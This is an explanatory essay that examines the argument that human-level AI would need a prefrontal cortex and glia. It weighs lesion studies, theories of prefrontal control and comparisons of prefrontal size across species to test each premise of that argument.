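# Whether human-level intelligence requires a prefrontal cortex and glia

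## The claim and what it would take to show it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could perform well on a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units whose connection strengths come from training. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces those units to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a switch that is either on or off. This model leaves out much of what real brains contain, and some people conclude that networks built on it will never reach general intelligence.

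1. Human intelligence depends on the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that handles context, empathy and insight, and on glia, the brain cells that are not neurons.
2. Artificial neural networks have neither.
3. Making a network larger adds only more of what it already has.
4. So larger networks will not reach general intelligence.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as stated, because premise 1 is about people and premise 2 is about machines. The argument also needs the premise that every general intelligence depends on whatever human intelligence depends on, and that is the hardest part to show.

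### The cells and the region

A neuron is a cell that receives chemical messengers, called neurotransmitters, mostly on branches called dendrites. Enough excitation sets off a burst of electricity, which travels down a long fibre, the axon, and makes its endings release neurotransmitter onto other neurons at junctions called synapses. Quanta Magazine puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, though other estimates of the connections are several times higher. Learning consists largely of changes in the strength of synapses.

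Glia come in three main kinds. Oligodendrocytes wrap axons in a fatty sheath that speeds up electrical signals. Microglia are the brain's immune cells, and they clear away debris and surplus synapses. Astrocytes are star-shaped cells whose fine branches wrap around synapses and blood vessels. They matter most here because they sit where neurons exchange signals. Neuroscientists use the term "tripartite synapse" when they count the astrocyte branch as a third part of the synapse, along with the sending and receiving neurons. In this model, neurotransmitter from the sending neuron also reaches receptors on the astrocyte, calcium inside the astrocyte rises, and the astrocyte may then release substances that strengthen or weaken the connection.

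In *Minding the Brain*, an excerpt from his book *Mindsight* (2010), the psychiatrist Daniel Siegel describes the frontal lobe from back to front. The first strip drives the voluntary muscles, and the strip in front of it plans movements. The prefrontal cortex, just behind the forehead, does not control muscles. Siegel links its outer parts to deliberate attention and its middle part to pausing before acting, insight, empathy and moral judgement.

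### What an artificial unit computes

An artificial unit is far simpler than any of these cells. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 4 has a total of 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. One common nonlinear function keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 2. If the second input rises to 6, the total drops to −1 and the output is 0. Training compares the network's final output with the desired one, then works backwards through the layers, adjusting every weight and bias slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

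A single unit of this kind cannot do much. For example, it cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 when both or neither are. For the unit to output 0 when both inputs are 0, the bias must be zero or less. For it to output 1 when only one input is 1, each weight must then be at least 1. But when both inputs are 1, the sum is then at least 2, and the output should be 0. Three such units can compute XOR. The first adds the two inputs, the second adds them and subtracts 1, and the third takes the first unit's output minus twice the second's.

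Biological neurons look better by this measure. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, an essay from the software research company Galois, cites evidence that a single neuron can solve XOR. Quanta Magazine reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron. These figures show that enough simple units, suitably arranged, can replace a complicated one, though critics of AI take them as a measure of what the artificial unit lacks.

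Scale means the number of parameters (the weights and biases), the amount of training data and the computation used for training. Scaling up a model means increasing these without changing its design. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) gives 340 million parameters for BERT, an early language model, and 175 billion for the later GPT-3. Both are transformers, the design behind current language models, which uses a step called self-attention to weigh other pieces of the input when it processes the current one. But they are different types of transformer, so the roughly fivehundredfold increase in parameters was not purely a change of scale.

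Premise 3 is therefore true of components but doubtful for abilities. Enlarging a network without changing its design adds no new kind of component, but it can add abilities, since three units can compute something that one cannot. We would need experiments, rather than a list of components, to find out whether a network gains, for example, the ability to handle context as it grows to billions of units.

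### Who argues which part

The trio "context, empathy, insight" resembles Siegel's work and may come from it indirectly, but this is unproven. Siegel's *The Mindful Brain* (2007) lists nine functions of the middle prefrontal regions: regulating the body, attuned communication, emotional balance, flexible response, empathy, "self-knowing awareness", the calming of fear, intuition and morality. The list includes empathy, but it includes insight only in Siegel's sense of self-knowledge. A critic of AI more likely means the sudden solution of a puzzle. Context is missing from this list and from the version in *The central role of mindful parenting in child’s emotional regulation*, a later paper that draws on the same line of work. It fits better with research on cognitive control, the ability to keep a goal or rule in mind and let it override habit. The trio therefore looks like a blend of two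 traditions.

Siegel's work would in any case be weak support for premise 1. He writes about psychotherapy, makes no claim about machines, and lists functions "correlated with activation" of these regions. A region can be active during a task that a person could perform without it. In *Mindfulness training and neural integration* (2007), a commentary in a neuroscience journal, he is even more careful, writing that midline prefrontal regions mediate these functions "in part".

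The neuroscientist Andrew Koob makes the boldest case for glia. In InformIT's extract from *The Root of Thought*, he proposes that glia store and process information and that neurons mainly carry signals between distant groups of them. Thinking of pizza, then mozzarella, then Italy would activate three glial centres in turn, with neurons carrying the signals between them. His evidence is that glia have receptors for input from neurons, signal back to them, and pass waves of calcium among themselves. He adds that Albert Einstein's brain had an unusual number of glia in one area thought to serve mathematics and language, and that glia are more numerous in more intelligent animals, though published figures for the ratio of glia to neurons disagree badly. The signalling is his strongest evidence, but it shows only that glia could take part in processing information, not that thoughts reside in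 them. A single brain cannot show whether extra glia caused anything.

Koob does not discuss AI. If he were right, the consequence for AI would be less dramatic than it seems, because someone could try to write a mathematical description of calcium waves that store and combine information, and build it into a program.

Galois does make the link to AI, complaining that glia are "totally unaccounted for in neural nets" despite growing evidence that they play an active part in learning. But the essay doesn't support the claim about the prefrontal cortex. Galois attributes intelligence to the whole brain working together, warns against overrating the cortex, and never mentions the prefrontal region. Galois also concedes that all the essay's biological objections might be irrelevant, since engineers didn't need to know much about horse physiology to replace the horse with the car.

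Sublime, a computer scientist, reaches a similar conclusion for engineering reasons that don't involve glia or the prefrontal cortex. He calls deep neural networks "poor candidates" for AGI for four reasons: their inputs and outputs have a fixed format, their training needs a differentiable error measure, they cannot incorporate hard rules, and they must be retrained from scratch if their architecture changes. His argument that training must eventually stop yielding gains is the nearest thing in this literature to a formal version of premise 3. He defines a learning capability L, which is positive when a trained network handles cases beyond its examples, zero when it handles only the examples, and negative when it fails even on those. He then states that L tends to zero as the number of examples grows relative to the network's complexity.

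That limit applies to a network that stays the same size while its data grow. Developers who scale up usually enlarge both, so the ratio need not rise. The stated properties are also inconsistent. Sublime says that L never falls as the ratio rises and that it ends at zero. L could then never have been above zero, so no network would ever generalise. This contradicts his own examples of systems that do, such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero, whose moves surprised champions.

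Atilgan (2025) takes the strongest position on scale in *The Biological Prerequisite for Artificial General Intelligence*, a self-published paper. He holds that neither more scale nor a new architecture will turn statistical computation into cognition, and compares the situation to regression: "A linear regression with a trillion parameters is still a linear regression." That is true because stacked linear steps reduce to a single linear step, but units with a nonlinearity between them gain new abilities when combined, as XOR shows. Simple Heart makes a more modest claim in *Why Brains Beat AI*, a lay essay that disclaims expertise in AI engineering. It counts hundreds of mechanisms in a neuroscience textbook, finds that AI mostly exploits one of them, the synaptic connection, and infers that progress may stall if intelligence is a product of more than synapses.

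No scholarly source appears to combine the prefrontal and glial claims into the single argument set out above. The argument therefore has no standard version, and evidence for one claim does not support the other, though the lack of a source does not make the argument wrong.

Some writers also oppose the whole approach. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that much of AI's recent success came as the field moved away from neuroscience, and that transformers are powerful and very unlike brains. In Psychiatric Times' *The Human Brain vs the Chatbot Brain* (2026), a psychiatrist and a physics student go further and expect AI to keep improving as long as people supply it with hardware, data and energy. They give no measurements for this, so their confidence about scale is no better supported than Atilgan's.

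### Three meanings of "requires"

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "requires" (or "depends on"), which can mean at least three things.

The claim can mean that the human brain cannot do without the part in question. Brain damage can provide evidence for this. If people who lose prefrontal tissue can no longer solve unfamiliar problems, the human brain needs that tissue to solve them. Glia are harder to test because they also keep neurons supplied and alive. An animal whose astrocytes have stopped working may think badly because its neurons lack basic support, as they would if the animal were short of oxygen. A useful experiment therefore has to block the signals that astrocytes send while leaving that support intact. Even a perfect result would apply only to brains. Human thought also needs a blood supply, but that doesn't show that a computer would need one to match human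 intelligence.

A second meaning is that every general intelligence needs the function that the part performs, even if something else performs it. Any system that copes with new situations may well have to keep a rule in mind despite conflicting habits, whether it does so with a prefrontal cortex, as people may, or with something else. The relevant evidence comes from animals with differently built brains, mathematical models precise enough to show what an astrocyte adds, and tests of AI systems on problems that weren't in their training. Some researchers who want more biology in AI want it in this sense. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine that adding biological detail would play a huge role in enabling networks to reason, but he thinks this requires no chemistry because programmers can translate what the molecules do into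 algorithms.

The strongest version of the claim is that no other material can replace brain tissue. Atilgan takes this position, allowing only two routes to AGI: a working connection between machines and living neural tissue, or a physical replica of the human neural system. He argues that a simulated neuron is no more a neuron than simulated water is wet. Supporting this position would require finding a property of living tissue that intelligent performance depends on and that no other material can supply. An artificial part that replaced brain tissue without changing performance would count against it. So would a good case for multiple realizability, the thesis, disputed among philosophers, that different physical structures can carry out the same mental function.

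The argument shifts between these meanings. Premise 1 is easiest to defend in the first sense, as a claim about human brains. Premise 2 is plainly true if it is about parts, since no language model contains an astrocyte. But to rule out general intelligence in a machine, premise 1 has to hold in the second or third sense. In the second sense, premise 2 must then mean that networks lack the functions, and nobody can settle that by looking at a wiring diagram.

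The conclusion can also be read as a weaker or a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that scale alone is not enough. A network with some astrocyte-like component might still succeed, because adding one changes the design. To test this claim, researchers would compare a larger version of one design with a differently built network of similar cost. Only the stronger claim, that human-level intelligence requires biological material, would rule out both scaling and redesign.

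### Intelligence and consciousness

Consciousness here means having experiences at all, so that there is something it is like to see red or be in pain. General intelligence is an ability that shows in performance. The two may occur together in people without one requiring the other. Sublime lists generality, adaptability, creativity, common sense and long-term memory among the marks of an AGI, and treats consciousness as optional because it is unclear how to assess it in a program or whether intelligence needs it.

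Atilgan includes consciousness in his definition of cognition and insists that the process, rather than the output, defines it. By that definition, a machine that did every task a person can do would still not qualify. He is free to define the word that way, but the claim that scale cannot reach general intelligence is then not a prediction about what machines will be able to do, and no test of an AI system could count against it. Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, similarly distinguishes researchers who want a machine that thinks like a human from those who only want one that solves a hard problem.

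The two questions are easiest to confuse when the subject is empathy. Cognitive empathy is the ability to understand what another person feels, and researchers can test it by describing situations and asking for judgements about the people in them. Emotional empathy means sharing the feeling, which a system without feelings cannot do, however well it answers. Someone who says that AI lacks empathy may mean either one, but only cognitive empathy bears directly on how well a machine can perform.

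## What people lose and keep after damage to the prefrontal cortex

According to premise 1, human intelligence depends on the prefrontal cortex. Neurologists and psychologists test this kind of claim with lesion studies. A lesion is a patch of damaged tissue, most often caused by a stroke, a head injury, or a tumour and the operation to remove it. Researchers give the same task to people with lesions in the region of interest, people with lesions elsewhere, and healthy people of similar age and education. If only the people with damage to that region do poorly, the region probably does something the task requires. Researchers include patients with damage elsewhere because any brain injury can leave a person tired, slow or depressed.

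Brain scans of healthy people record where blood flow changes during a task. They test whether the task requires a particular region less directly than studies of brain damage do, because a region can be active without being necessary. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, give language as an example. Scans often show activity on both sides of the brain, but the damage that disrupts language is mostly on the left.

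A patient's failure on a task after brain damage has several possible explanations. Regions that share an artery tend to die together in a stroke, so a region that contributes nothing to a task can seem essential because its neighbour is. Damage may also cut the fibres beneath the cortex, which disconnects regions that are themselves intact. Normal performance is easier to interpret. If someone does a task normally after losing a region completely, their brain no longer needs that region for the task. It could have needed the region before the injury, because surviving tissue may take over some of the lost work in the following months.

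### IQ, unfamiliar problems and everyday life

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of the skull of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. Loring and Meador quote a local newspaper's report that he was "in full possession of his reason" that afternoon. Later accounts describe a change in his character, but nobody measured his intelligence.

A patient known as EVR provides better evidence. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe a man who was prudent and responsible at work and at home until age 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the region. Eslinger and Damasio, who published the case in 1985, found that his IQ was still well above average. But he lost jobs, went bankrupt, divorced twice and could spend hours choosing a restaurant.

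John Duncan, a neuroscientist in Cambridge, has argued that IQ tests miss the part of intelligence that the prefrontal cortex serves. The alternative is that the prefrontal cortex matters for running a life but not for intelligence. The standard clinical IQ test, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, partly tests vocabulary and other knowledge acquired long before the injury. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge, and psychologists measure it with puzzles made of shapes or letters. In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995) found that frontal patients with superior Wechsler scores scored 20 to 60 points lower on a test of fluid intelligence. Even the smallest of these gaps is large, because most IQ scales set the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread, at 15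 points.

But the finding came from comparing three frontal patients with five patients who had damage elsewhere, and a much larger study did not support it. Tranel and colleagues gave a puzzle test from a newer version of the Wechsler scale to 80 patients with prefrontal damage and 80 with damage outside the frontal lobes, and the two groups did about equally well.

Woolgar, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, suspected that such comparisons were too coarse. In healthy people, tests of fluid intelligence activate particular patches of the frontal lobe and the parietal lobe behind it. These patches are called the multiple-demand network because many kinds of difficult task activate them. Woolgar and colleagues studied 80 patients with damage to the cortex. Damage to each of these patches predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but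 damage outside them did not.

In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues later analysed the same 80 patients to measure how strongly damage to the multiple-demand system was related to loss of intelligence. Few people take an intelligence test before a stroke, so the researchers estimated each patient's earlier score from age and a reading test, using a formula fitted to 33 healthy people. They then subtracted the patient's actual score from this estimate to calculate the loss. To measure the damage, they laid each lesion over a map of multiple-demand activity in 63 healthy people, giving a damaged point more weight if more of those people had shown activity there.

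The correlation between this measure of damage and the change in score was −0.30, or −0.26 in the 44 patients with frontal lesions. The link is real but weak. Damage accounts for about 9% of the variation between patients, or 7% in the frontal group (the square of each correlation), and the rest has other sources. Damage to the language areas, measured the same way, had almost no relationship with fluid intelligence (0.04), but it did predict how many words beginning with a given letter patients could produce.

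Cipolotti and colleagues carried out the largest study of this ability, with 227 patients who had damage on one side of the brain. They used 12 puzzles from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which a person picks the missing piece of a pattern.

| Group | People | Average correct out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 165 | 8.67 |
| Left frontal damage | 69 | 7.71 |
| Right frontal damage | 77 | 6.49 |
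| Left damage outside the frontal lobe | 39 | 8.00 |
| Right damage outside the frontal lobe | 42 | 8.14 |

After adjusting for age and reading score, both frontal groups did worse than the healthy group, and patients with right frontal damage did worse than those with left. Patients with damage elsewhere did not differ reliably from healthy people. The gap between the right frontal and healthy groups was about 0.9 of the healthy group's standard deviation. There was no such gap on the four easiest puzzles, so the right frontal patients had understood what to do.

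Cipolotti and colleagues also tried to account for regions that are often damaged together. They divided the brain into small blocks and recorded two kinds of link between them: how often the same lesion damaged both blocks, and how badly patients with that shared damage did on the puzzles. A statistical model that kept the two kinds of link separate fitted the data far better than one that mixed them at random. To check their method, they simulated deficits for their patients using known maps of brain function, and the method recovered those maps more accurately than the usual one did.

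The real data pointed to two folds of the right prefrontal cortex, the middle and inferior frontal gyri, and to the neighbouring strips that serve movement and touch. Those strips are not prefrontal, so a "right frontal" finding is not quite the same as a "prefrontal" one.

The two groups of researchers disagree about the parietal lobe. In the 2010 data, a handful of parietal patients showed a strong relationship between multiple-demand damage and lost fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.65). Cipolotti and colleagues had more parietal patients and found almost no relationship (−0.06). They also found no effect of multiple-demand damage overall, but only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had escaped such damage, so the comparison group was small. Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, studied 241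 patients and linked lower general intelligence to damage in both frontal and parietal cortex and in the fibres that connect regions. This supports a wider network, but they measured intelligence with a broad set of mental tests, not only unfamiliar puzzles. Later work by Cipolotti's group again favours the right frontal lobe. Neuroscience News' *Critical Hub for Logical Thinking Identified* reports a close connection between the network patients need for reasoning and the one they need for fluid intelligence.

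On either account, frontal damage lowers fluid intelligence on average, which is good support for premise 1 as a claim about human brains. But the loss is partial. The right frontal patients still solved more than half the puzzles, while guessing among the eight options would give about 1.5 correct answers. Only 43% of them, and 22% of the left frontal patients, scored more than 1.5 standard deviations below the healthy average. Wider damage could well cause a larger loss, since each of these patients still had an undamaged hemisphere and the study left out people with serious language or perceptual problems.

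Loss of fluid intelligence does not fully explain problems like EVR's either. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, trace research on this to Shallice and Burgess, who showed in 1991 that complex, lifelike tasks reveal problems that the usual tests of frontal function miss. Such a task might be a list of errands in a shopping street, with a few rules to follow and nobody to give prompts. According to *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, a paper from a group that has tested several kinds of frontal patient, lower fluid intelligence explains poor results on several classic tests, but not on tests that require people to manage several goals at once. General intelligence has to cover both kinds of task, and a high score on puzzles does not guarantee that a person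 or a machine can organise an afternoon.

### Context and the force of habit

The right response to the same event can depend on context, so a person might answer a ringing telephone at home but not in someone else's office. In an influential 2001 paper, *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed that the prefrontal cortex maintains a pattern of activity representing the current goal or rule, and that this pattern biases the pathways elsewhere in the brain that connect perception to action. *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions*, an editorial on research in this field, includes theirs among the theories in which the frontal lobes exert general control whatever type of information a task involves.

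The standard illustration is the Stroop task. A person sees the word "red" printed in green ink and has to name the ink. Reading is the stronger habit, so the word gets in the way. Suppose that the word pushes the response "red" with a strength of 3, while the ink pushes "green" with a strength of 2. With nothing else at work, the person says "red". Now suppose that prefrontal activity representing the instruction "name the ink" adds 2 to the ink pathway. "Green" wins by 4 to 3, although the reading pathway is as strong as before. (The numbers are invented, but the competition works this way in the theory.)

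In this account, the prefrontal cortex neither reads the word nor recognises the colour, so damage to it should spare both abilities and cause trouble mainly when habit and instruction conflict. The damage should also allow a person to know a rule and still break it. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* describes this failure, called goal neglect, as characteristic of people with major frontal damage.

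The function this theory describes can also be copied without copying the tissue. In 1990, Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland had simulated the Stroop task with a small artificial neural network in which a few units represented the instruction and supplied the bias. Their program reproduced the main pattern of human reaction times. This shows that the basic mechanism doesn't require a biological prefrontal cortex, though it doesn't show that a large language model controls its habits equally well on harder tasks.

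Results from patients fit the theory reasonably well. Chan, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, found that frontal patients did 0.69 standard deviations worse than healthy people on the Stroop task. If the scores are normally distributed, the average patient did worse than about three-quarters of the healthy group. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence. Patients with left frontal damage were much slower than those with right frontal damage, although that comparison included only 20 patients. The patients with left-sided damage also produced fewer words in a fluency test, so part of their slowness may have come from trouble producing speech rather than trouble keeping the instruction in mind.

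Cipolotti and colleagues used a different test of the same ability, in which people must finish a sentence with a word that makes no sense. Given "He unlocked the door with his", they must avoid "key". On a scale where higher is better, frontal patients averaged 3.9, against 5.8 for patients with damage elsewhere and 6.0 for healthy people. On this test, patients with right frontal damage did worse than those with left frontal damage. The opposite results on the two tests make it unlikely that a single prefrontal spot handles context.

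In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. They aren't told the sorting rule, only whether each choice was right. After a run of correct answers, the examiner changes the rule without warning. Patients with frontal damage often keep sorting by the old rule, an error called perseveration. In Miller and Cohen's theory, the pattern of prefrontal activity has failed to update, so it favours the wrong neural pathway or none.

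Card sorting is less closely linked to the prefrontal cortex than its reputation suggests. Roca, Parr and colleagues, in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, found that patients' fluid intelligence explained their whole deficit in card sorting. The test may therefore add little to what unfamiliar puzzles already measure. Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry, in *Two systems for empathy*, gave the test to small groups of patients. Those with ventromedial damage made 11 perseverative errors on average, those with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus made 16, and those with damage outside the frontal lobes made 13. None of the differences was reliable. Failing at card sorting doesn't, on its own, establish that someone has prefrontal damage.

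### Understanding other people and sharing their feelings

*Two systems for empathy* is mainly about whether brain damage can impair cognitive empathy (understanding others) without impairing emotional empathy (sharing their feelings), and vice versa. If damage in one place impairs understanding but spares sharing, and damage in another place does the reverse, the two abilities probably depend on at least partly different tissue. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. The first result alone would not be enough, because understanding might simply be the harder of the two, so that any damage would affect it first. The reverse result rules out that explanation.

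Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues compared 11 patients with ventromedial damage, 8 with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, 11 with damage outside the frontal lobes, and 34 healthy people. Everyone filled in a questionnaire about their own empathy, judged emotions from 52 photographs of eyes, and answered questions about stories that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In a story of this type, Ann puts her keys in a drawer and leaves. Ben moves them, unaware that Ann is watching through the door. To answer correctly, a participant must recognize that Ben thinks Ann still believes the keys are in the drawer.

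The ventromedial patients did worse than the other groups on the stories and reported less cognitive empathy. On the scale for taking other people's point of view, which runs from −14 to 14, they averaged −2.5, compared with 5.1 for healthy people. The inferior frontal patients did worse at recognising emotions from eyes, and the paper reports that they had less emotional empathy. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, lesion size, depression and verbal ability.

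The emotional half of the result is less secure. The questionnaire has two emotional scales, one for concern about others and one for personal distress. Averaging the printed group means for these scales gives about 3.2 for the inferior frontal patients and 2.8 for healthy people, the opposite of the reported deficit. Either the table contains an error or the analysis needs rechecking. The photographs provide separate evidence, but they test whether patients can recognise an emotion in someone's eyes, not whether they share it.

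Another weakness of the questionnaire is that it asks people with brain damage to judge themselves. Scores for taking another's point of view correlated only weakly with performance on the stories (0.20), and the correlation was not statistically significant. The damage also affected patients differently. Seven patients scored at least one standard deviation below average on the combined cognitive measures, including only five of the 11 in the ventromedial group. The researchers separately examined seven patients with damage further back, mostly in the temporal and parietal lobes, and found that they did badly on the stories too. Theory of mind in humans therefore seems to need more than the prefrontal cortex.

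Theory of mind may not need all the prefrontal areas that scans suggest it does. In 2004 Bird and colleagues described G.T., a woman whose stroke had destroyed much of the inner surface of both frontal lobes, including areas that become active in healthy people during theory-of-mind tasks. She had trouble with planning and memory, but her theory of mind was close to normal. The researchers concluded that the destroyed areas were not necessary for it. Recordings from single prefrontal neurons during belief tasks have the same limit as scans, because they show that the neurons are active but not that the task depends on them.

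A single case can count against the claim that a brain region is necessary, because if the claim were true, nobody should be able to manage without that region. G.T.'s brain may have reorganised after the stroke, but that would mean other tissue was able to take over the region's functions. She kept the outer parts of her prefrontal cortex, so her case does not show that she could have managed without all of it.

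The kind of injury may also explain the difference between G.T. and the ventromedial patients. Eight of those 11 patients had suffered head injuries, which can tear fibres throughout the brain. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues excluded people whose scans showed such tearing but acknowledge that some may have had more widespread damage than the scans revealed. If so, some of the damage that impaired theory of mind was outside the areas the researchers mapped.

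### When losing control helps

The most surprising result comes from insight puzzles. Reverberi and colleagues (2005), in *Better without (lateral) frontal cortex?*, used matchsticks to form false equations in Roman numerals, which people had to make true by moving one stick. An example of the hardest type is III = III + III, which becomes true when the plus sign is turned into a second equals sign, giving III = III = III. Most people don't consider this because they assume that an equation has one equals sign and that only the numbers can change.

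The researchers predicted that damage to the lateral (outer) prefrontal cortex would make these problems easier. They relied on the neuroscientist Chris Frith's theory that this region narrows the responses a person considers suitable for a task. Narrowing usually helps, but it makes a problem harder when the answer lies outside the usual range. Of the patients with lateral frontal damage, 82% solved the hardest problems, compared with 43% of healthy people.

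The result fits well with Miller and Cohen's theory. A bias towards responses that suit the instruction leads to the right answer in the Stroop task, but a similar bias leads away from it in the matchstick problem. A person with a weaker bias makes more mistakes when a habit conflicts with a rule, but is freer to try an unusual move. So, at least for problems of this type, less control over which responses fit the situation can mean more insight, which puts the "context" and "insight" parts of the original argument in tension.

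The study included only 35 patients and 23 healthy people, so 43% of the healthy group is just 10 people. Bieth (2024) cites several studies in which patients with prefrontal lesions did worse on creativity tasks, and concludes that the frontal lobes are critical for creative thinking. Creativity tests often ask for many ideas, or for ideas that are both unusual and useful. To do well, a person has to search memory and reject poor ideas, which the matchstick problem hardly requires. Bieth also criticises many earlier studies for comparing patients by broad region, which could hide a benefit from damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex if damage to another part did harm. The matchstick result refutes the claim that every kind of insight needs an intact lateral prefrontal cortex, but it does not show that insight survives without any prefrontal cortex, since these patients had lost only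 part of theirs.

### Partial damage and damage in infancy

No patient described here had lost the whole prefrontal cortex and nothing else. Even massive damage tends to spare part of it and extend to other brain areas. Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues describe PG, a woman in whom a herpes infection of the brain had destroyed large prefrontal areas on both sides, in *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*. She was inattentive, swung between impulsiveness and apathy, and did little on her own initiative except eat and play games. But the infection had largely spared the upper outer part of her prefrontal cortex, and it had also damaged her temporal lobes. We therefore can't tell from her case what a person with no prefrontal cortex could do, or how much of her trouble came from the frontal damage alone.

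People injured as adults also acquired most of their knowledge before the injury. EVR had 35 years to learn how people behave and what they expect of each other. Researchers can study people with prefrontal damage from infancy to ask whether the region is needed to learn such things. Anderson and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex*, studied two young adults whose prefrontal damage occurred before the age of 16 months. A car had run over one, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents.

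As adults, the two had normal basic mental abilities but lied, stole, neglected their own children and failed to plan for the future. Their behaviour resembled that of patients like EVR, but adults with later damage can usually still explain what a person ought to do in a social or moral dilemma, even if they do not act on it. These two reasoned about such dilemmas at the level of young children. The prefrontal cortex may therefore matter more for learning social and moral rules than for retaining them.

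Infancy is also when the brain is best at reorganising. Children who lose the language areas of the left hemisphere early in life often learn to speak with the help of the right. Yet these two people did not develop normal social behaviour, which suggests that other regions cannot easily take over this role from the damaged ones. Their general mental abilities did develop normally, but much of their prefrontal tissue remained, so we cannot tell whether that tissue or the rest of the brain made this possible.

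## Comparisons between species

Comparisons between species can test whether animals with more prefrontal cortex or more glia are more intelligent, and whether any animal is intelligent without them. A correlation across species would be weak evidence for premise 1, because large-brained animals differ from small-brained ones in many ways, but a single clear exception would be strong evidence against it.

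### The size of the prefrontal cortex

The belief that humans have an unusually large prefrontal cortex goes back at least to the early twentieth-century German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann. According to the review *The prefrontal cortex*, he put its share of the surface of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) at up to 29% in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 11.5% in rhesus monkeys.

Researchers disagree about whether humans have a disproportionately large prefrontal cortex. Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, analysed five data sets and concluded that human frontal lobes are about as large as expected given the size of the rest of the brain. Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, counted cells in one hemisphere from each of eight primate species. The prefrontal region held about 8%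 of the cortex's neurons in both humans and the other primates. But Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, scanned the brains of 60 humans, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques, and found that the region takes up a larger share of the cortex in humans.

Part of the disagreement is about where the prefrontal cortex ends. Gabi and colleagues counted everything in front of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. That border is easy to find in any primate brain, but it follows a landmark rather than differences in the tissue. Donahue and colleagues based their border mainly on the tissue. Prefrontal areas usually have at least a thin layer of small, densely packed neurons that the movement areas behind them lack. They then measured the same brains using both borders. The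 last column below, calculated from their averages, compares the prefrontal cortex, as defined by the tissue border, with the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex.

| Species | Share of cortex, callosum border | Share of cortex, tissue border | Prefrontal volume ÷ primary visual volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 15% | 21% | 7.5 |
| Chimpanzee | 14% | 17% | 3.1 |
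| Macaque | 10% | 13% | 1.3 |

With the callosum border, humans barely differ from chimpanzees. That border leaves out some prefrontal tissue in all three species, and the most in humans. Moving the border backwards has an even larger effect. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, cites a count in which about 29% of the human cortex's neurons are prefrontal when the areas that prepare movements are included.

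The researchers also disagree about what size to expect. Barton and Venditti point out that raw size is a poor guide, since sea lions have more frontal cortex than baboons, and llamas have more than macaques. A simple percentage can mislead too, because some parts of the brain grow faster than others as brains get larger. In *The scaling of frontal cortex in primates and carnivores*, Bush and Allman (2004) studied 43 mammal species and found that in primates the frontal cortex grows as the rest of the cortex raised to the power 1.18, so if the rest doubles, the frontal cortex becomes about 2.3 times as large. A primate with a bigger brain should therefore have a bigger frontal share, even if nothing unusual happened in its evolution.

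Applying this rule to Donahue and colleagues' volumes gives a rough idea of how unusual humans are. The human cortex outside the prefrontal region is 3.7 times as large as the chimpanzee's. Raised to the power 1.18, that is about 4.6, so a chimpanzee's 23 cubic centimetres of prefrontal cortex should become about 108 in a human. The same calculation from the macaque gives about 95. The measured human volume is 105. This cannot settle the matter, because the rule is for the whole frontal cortex and not the prefrontal part alone, but it shows how the prefrontal share of the cortex can be larger in humans than in other primates and still be roughly what is expected for a primate with so large a brain.

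Donahue and colleagues accept that the two findings are compatible. With only three species, they could not fit a reliable trend to the other primates and test humans against it. But they reasonably object to comparing the prefrontal cortex with the whole cortex, because other areas that serve complex thought have also expanded, which makes prefrontal growth look ordinary. Human prefrontal growth looks enormous when compared with the primary visual cortex, but that area grows slowly as brains enlarge, so many other regions would also look large beside it.

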